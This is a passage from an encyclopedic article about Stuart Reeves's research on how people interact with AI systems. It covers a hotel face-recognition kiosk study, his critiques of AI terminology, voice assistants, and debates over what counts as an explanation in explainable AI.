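Nottingham was also a partner, with King's College London, in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a national effort to make such machines trustworthy. The University of Southampton led the hub, which began in September 2020 with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funding body. It received £12 million of a £33 million programme, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. The announcement describes autonomous systems as technologies that gather information about their surroundings, learn, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. They include software as well as cars, drones and robots.

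The hub's job was to coordinate research groups at the programme's other "nodes", which worked on problems such as security and resilience, and to connect them with industry, government and the public. Sarvapali Ramchurn led the hub from Southampton, and Derek McAuley led Nottingham's part. The Mixed Reality Laboratory's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020) lists Joel Fischer as the contact. Neither announcement mentions Reeves, but Horizon Digital Economy Research names him as the leader of a separate project, Robots Mediating Interaction. Both the 2025 street paper and the museum paper also acknowledge funding from Responsible AI UK for the project Robots in Public.

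### Face recognition at hotel check-in

*The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work* (Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves, 2022) examines a face recognition check-in kiosk that required users to do much more than stand in front of it. The kiosk was used at three hotels in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, all belonging to a Chinese self-service chain. Xinzhi Xu worked at the hotels as a part-time intern during fifteen months of fieldwork between 2019 and 2021, and the team collected 78 hours of video.

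The kiosk checked whether guests were who they claimed to be. This is different from surveillance, which may pick a face out of a crowd without the person's knowledge. Hotel guests knew about the camera and generally wanted it to recognise them.

After reading a guest's ID card, the kiosk gave six spoken instructions: close your eyes, open your eyes, shake your head, stay still, open your mouth, close your mouth. It could recognise the guest at any point. If it had not recognised the guest after three rounds of instructions, it announced a failure and the guest had to start again. One guest succeeded in nine seconds, after shaking his head. Another went through all three rounds, stopped responding to the instructions about the mouth, swore when the attempt failed, and succeeded on the second attempt, 63 seconds after first starting.

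The recordings contain 412 attempts to check in. In 51 of them, a problem with the card, the booking or the system kept the guest from reaching the instructions. The other 361 all ended in recognition, although hotel staff helped in about 70. Of these successes, 22% came in the first round, 64% in the second or third, and 13% after at least one failure message.

Many guests prepared for face recognition before any sign of trouble. They stepped back to position their face on the screen, or took off hats, glasses and masks without being told. Companions helped too. One roommate told a guest to look at the camera and then said, "Ah, the glasses." Roommates also kept their own faces out of view. One guest told hers to "go, go, go away" and, when he had moved, to "go further".

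When the kiosk repeated an instruction, guests could tell that something was wrong but not what. The Kents had the same difficulty with the Echo's error messages. One guest closed his eyes for 0.3 seconds in the first round and 1.1 seconds in the second, when he kept them shut until he heard the instruction to open them. Guests who had only blinked already had their eyes open when they heard "open your eyes". Of these 205 guests, 126 did nothing and 47 opened their eyes wider.

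Greiffenhagen and colleagues argue that guests soon learned that the instructions came in pairs. Only 31% of those who closed their eyes kept them closed until the next instruction, whereas 94% of those who later opened their mouths held them open. This difference gives the argument some support, but people may simply find it more natural to blink than to open and shut their mouths quickly. Comparing the first and second rounds of the same instruction is a better test. The researchers report that many more guests kept their eyes closed the second time, though their figures for this are unclear.

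The researchers call this effort self-disciplining work, meaning that people control their faces and bodies to suit what they think the machine requires. The videos clearly show people doing this, but not which adjustments helped, because the researchers could not see how the software reached its decisions. A guest who took off her glasses and then succeeded might have succeeded with them on.

The exercises may also have had another purpose. Face recognition systems often require movement to check that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. If that was the purpose here, guests would still have had to do some of this work even if the software matched faces perfectly. Clearer feedback would still have spared them much of the guessing.

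The performance could be embarrassing. One roommate smiled at a guest who was following the instructions, and another jokingly gave a guest a gentle kick. *The disciplined customer* (Xu and Greiffenhagen, 2024), a follow-up without Reeves, examined 674 check-ins and found that guests were doing work that hotel staff used to do.

In April 2024 the Chinese authorities told hotels not to force face scans on guests who show valid ID, according to Radio Free Asia's *No more facial scans needed at check-in, China tells hotels*. Greiffenhagen and colleagues warn that a kiosk like this one could exclude people who cannot close their eyes, shake their heads or open their mouths on request, so an alternative to face scans matters particularly to them.

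## His arguments about AI and explanation

Engineers call what the hotel kiosk did face recognition, and they say that such software learns from examples. In *Being Smart About Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2022 guest post on a blog about language and social interaction, Reeves puts "learn" and "recognise" in quotation marks. He accepts that AI had become vastly more powerful over the previous decade. Graphics processors had made old neural network techniques practical, and the internet had supplied the training data. But he calls the popular picture of AI "conceptually wrong", though "technically accurate".

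Reeves argues that part of the mistake is to confuse "the form of an artifact with its meaning", a phrase he takes from the linguist Emily Bender. He writes that producing a news article doesn't make a system a journalist. Journalists also have to protect their sources and answer to an editor, which readers can't see in the text.

People who talk about AI also tend to leave out the work of designing, building and running it. Reeves points out that it takes a great many people to train a system to recognise a sheep or the word "hello". Public spectacles, such as the chess matches of IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, draw attention to the machine and away from these people. He thinks this makes it easier to avoid responsibility when a system repeats a stereotype or shuts people out of jobs. This argument would hold even if he were wrong about meaning, because a company that screens applicants with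 biased software is responsible for the results however well the software understands their CVs.

Reeves credits earlier researchers with much of this. In her photocopier study, Lucy Suchman criticised AI researchers for treating a plan as an adequate description of what people do. Someone may plan to make two-sided copies of a report, but still has to work out what to do when the machine stops halfway. Graham Button and colleagues argued in *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (1995) that a machine may do things that look human, but that confusing these with human action is a conceptual mistake. Reeves thinks the problems they found have only grown.

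He also warns ethnomethodologists that AI researchers may expect them to supply "implications for design". HCI researchers came to expect this because they want to improve designs. He says they also tried to "domesticate" ethnomethodology by turning Suchman's critique into something called "situated action theory". *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024), a review of 53 studies of AI by ethnomethodologists and conversation analysts, similarly reports that computer scientists have usually absorbed such research as user studies, and that it has not substantially changed how they design and test technology. Reeves partly blames his own field for repeating its old arguments with sociology to people who had no stake in them.

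### The same words for different things

In a longer essay, *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Reeves asks how far these fields can work together. Two bodies of thought are incommensurable when they have no common measure, so people can use the same word to mean different things.

"Learning" is one such word. Engineers borrowed it from everyday speech and gave it a technical sense, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until it makes fewer errors on a set of examples. The technical sense then enters general use and blends with the everyday one. Someone who hears that a program has learned to recognise faces may imagine a receptionist getting to know the regulars. Reeves suggests that the question of whether machines can think may be easier to deal with than a modest term like "parsing", presumably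 because fewer people notice when such a term changes its meaning.

He follows Button and colleagues in treating such confusions as category mistakes. This is the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for assigning something to the wrong logical type, as when a visitor who has toured all the Oxford colleges asks where the university is. Reeves thinks, for example, that researchers in the field of natural language understanding do not use "understanding" in its ordinary sense.

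This complaint differs from that of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that the AI of the 1960s and 1970s lacked essentials such as a body and tacit knowledge. An engineer can answer Dreyfus by trying to add what is missing, but if Button is right, there is nothing to add, because the researchers misdescribed the project from the start. Reeves is just as unconvinced by people who regard machine intelligence as a "done deal" that only awaits better technology, and accuses them of self-delusion. The harms he discusses are bias, the misuse of recognition software and the evasion of responsibility, and he does not discuss catastrophic risk.

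Reeves regards the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy came up with for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, as more an aspiration than a description. Researchers can drop the label from projects that disappoint, and people stop applying it to successes that have become ordinary, such as spam filters and auto-correct. Spectacular systems keep it, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Reeves uses "agentification" for the habit of admiring such a system in isolation from the people and circumstances that produced it.

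The essay sets out several ways for ethnomethodologists to engage with AI research. They could try to persuade AI researchers to adopt their methods or concepts, which Reeves calls "evangelism", or supply useful findings without expecting to change anyone's thinking, which he calls "service". Some studies do both. Reeves places his own work nearer to service, and he admits that much of what his team had to say about voice assistants felt like a rerun of Suchman and Button. Ethnomethodologists could also acquire the technical skills themselves and describe the work of AI from the inside, an approach he calls "hybridity". Or they could concentrate on criticism, including criticism of newer concepts such as "explainable AI".

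He is cautiously hopeful about hybrid studies. His example is his team's Wizard of Oz paper, which examined one of robotics' own research methods.

In *The (Ir)relevance of Ethnomethodology and Conversation Analysis for Technology Companies*, Damien Rudaz (2025) shows incommensurability in practice at a company that made social robots. He studied the company for several years, including its meetings with engineers and designers. It drew on people's practical know-how for inspiration, but much of that know-how "leaked out" when it was written up in user experience reports. A report might reduce a well-timed pause to a number of milliseconds and lose whatever made it well timed. Rudaz blames the assumption that analysts can extract rules from human conduct for engineers to program into a robot. This supports Reeves's worry about service, but the evidence comes from rule-based robots, and a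 large language model does not need an analyst to write out the rules of conversation for it.

### Are AI systems participants?

In *Conversational AI*, a chapter in *The SAGE Handbook of Digital Society*, Reeves and Porcheron (2022) challenge the idea of the AI system as a participant in social interaction. They criticise the "Computers are Social Actors" theory, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

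Nass and colleagues argued that social behaviour is so well practised that people apply its rules to a computer without thinking, even when they know it is a computer. The theory offers an explanation for why people might be polite to a machine. In everyday life, for example, praise from somebody else counts for more than self-praise, and Nass and colleagues held that people judge computers by the same rule.

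Reeves and Porcheron reply with four fragments from the Echo recordings, in which people seem far from mindless. At a family dinner, Susan asks Carl and the children how to tell the device that she has bought some of the things on her shopping list. She happens to say its wake word, so it reads out the list. She is surprised and somebody laughs, but nobody tells the Echo off for interrupting, as they might a person. Carl then suggests a command, timing it for a gap in the Echo's speech and leaving out the wake word so that the device won't take his advice to Susan as a request. In another home, Joanne falters halfway through a question about a song, and Rob quietly supplies the title for her to say aloud.

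Reeves and Porcheron call this "regulation". People manage what the device hears, who gets to use it and what happens to its output, and they adapt their ordinary conversational skills to its quirks. In the chapter, Reeves and Porcheron advise designers to understand this work before trying to build systems that participate better. They also think a rule about being polite to machines cannot account for Isabel's teasing apology to the Echo at the New Year's party.

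The fragments are good evidence that these people's behaviour was not "mindless", but weaker evidence against the theory as a whole. In all four, people speak to the device in front of others, whereas a person alone with a chatbot has nobody else there to hear or tease. Recordings also can't rule out an automatic social response underneath the skilful one, which is what Nass and colleagues used experiments to look for.

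### What counts as an explanation

Explainable AI is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. A typical product is a chart showing how much each of a patient's details raised their predicted risk of returning to hospital. In *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?* (Albert, Buschmeier et al., 2023), Reeves and twelve co-authors, including Porcheron and Pelikan, question whether technical measures of such products capture what it takes to explain something. They presented the paper at a conference in Paderborn, Germany.

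They argue that explaining is something people do together. It takes at least two parties at a particular moment, and both have to keep contributing, since the person receiving the explanation shows what she has and hasn't followed. An explanation that ignores this may be technically accurate but still not satisfy her. According to Horizon's news item on the paper, *What counts as explanation in social interaction?*, the team wanted to encourage critical reflection on the technical idea of explanation, not to devise a general measure of its own.

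*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) illustrates the difference with a scenario. Margaret, who is 72 and lives alone, uses an app that tracks her symptoms and medication. One evening it advises her to discuss something with her doctor. She asks, "What did I say that worried you?" The app lists fatigue on five of the last seven days, an average blood pressure of 142/91 over two weeks and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads this twice, puts the phone down and never mentions it to the doctor. The figures are correct, but Margaret asked what she had *said*, and only the fatigue is clearly something she told the app.

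In an invented alternative, the app first reminds Margaret that she reported feeling tired on five days that week. She asks whether that isn't normal at her age. Her question shows that she thinks tiredness is the whole problem, so the app adds that her blood pressure has also been high for two weeks and that she seems to have missed some of her tablets. It suggests that she tell the doctor about all three. Both versions give the same facts, so a test of whether the explanation matched the data would score them equally, although only the second addresses Margaret's misunderstanding.

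Conversation can also make a bad explanation more convincing. Mathur and Desai describe a man called David, who asks an AI travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It answers that it gave priority to family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the model produced a plausible reason afterwards. Asking more questions might only get him more plausible reasons. An engineer could learn more by removing the mention of the child from the conversation and checking whether the recommendation changed.

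This is one reason to keep technical audits. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, list others, including legal requirements and accountability. *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on standardising how researchers evaluate explanation methods, adds debugging. Someone investigating whether a bank's model penalised applicants for their postcodes needs a method that works the same way on every case, regardless of how well each applicant phrased a question.

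Albert and colleagues need not dispute this. They accept that transparent models can help explain the systems used in legal, financial and medical decisions. Their argument counts against the narrower practice of treating a good score on such a measure as proof that the person affected has understood.

### More capable models

Reeves wrote both of his 2022 essays before ChatGPT's release. Models have become far more capable since then, which affects some of his claims more than others.

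Several of his arguments are about what words mean, which greater capability doesn't settle by itself. If being a journalist involves answering to an editor and to readers, writing better articles is not enough to make a system a journalist. Making face matching more accurate also doesn't make it the same as what a receptionist does when she greets a regular guest.

Reeves could still be wrong about them. Ethnomethodologists, like the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, hold that words get their meaning from how people use them. If people come to say seriously that a chatbot understood their question, and act accordingly, the ordinary meaning of "understood" may have shifted, and Reeves could not dismiss the new use just by appealing to the old one. He could reply that people are speaking loosely, as they do when they say that a car doesn't want to start. To decide, one would have to look at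 how people talk when something depends on it, such as when they argue about whose fault it was that a chatbot's advice went wrong.

Other claims are predictions. Reeves and Porcheron doubted that better voice assistants would overturn their findings, because people would still have to learn how a device behaves and tailor what they say to it. On his homepage, Reeves writes that despite the hype about AI and robots, "we are better off looking at concrete examples" of them in use. Testing the prediction this way would require examples newer than the Echo recordings.

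In *Everything Counts* (2025), Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář compared visitors talking to Pepper, a rule-based robot, in a museum in 2022 with people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025 while playing cards or reading the newspaper. ChatGPT was far better at composing an answer but had improved much less at judging when to speak. It appeared to treat a long enough silence as the end of a turn, as Pepper did, so even an encouraging "uh huh" could set off a response. In both settings, people adjusted how they talked because anything they said might trigger the machine.

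This supports the prediction, but the evidence is a close analysis of only a few excerpts. Rudaz and colleagues ask whether better microphones have made the problem worse, since a device that picks up more speech has more chances to respond when nobody wants it to. They also describe experimental systems that use grammar, intonation and sometimes gaze to predict when a speaker will finish. Almost no commercial products used such systems in 2025, but if they spread, people may have much less of this work to do.

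Some of these limits come from the tools that developers use. Rudaz (2026), in *Social robots as designed artifacts*, studied programmers at Aldebaran, the company that developed Pepper. Their software made it awkward to have the robot say "uhh" or carry on talking after a silence. Rudaz found that these limits came from assumptions about what talking to a robot involves, not from technical necessity, and he thinks those assumptions still matter for chatbots built on generative AI. This supports Reeves's advice to study the people who build a system as well as the system itself. It also means that better tools may remove difficulties that look like permanent features of talking to machines.
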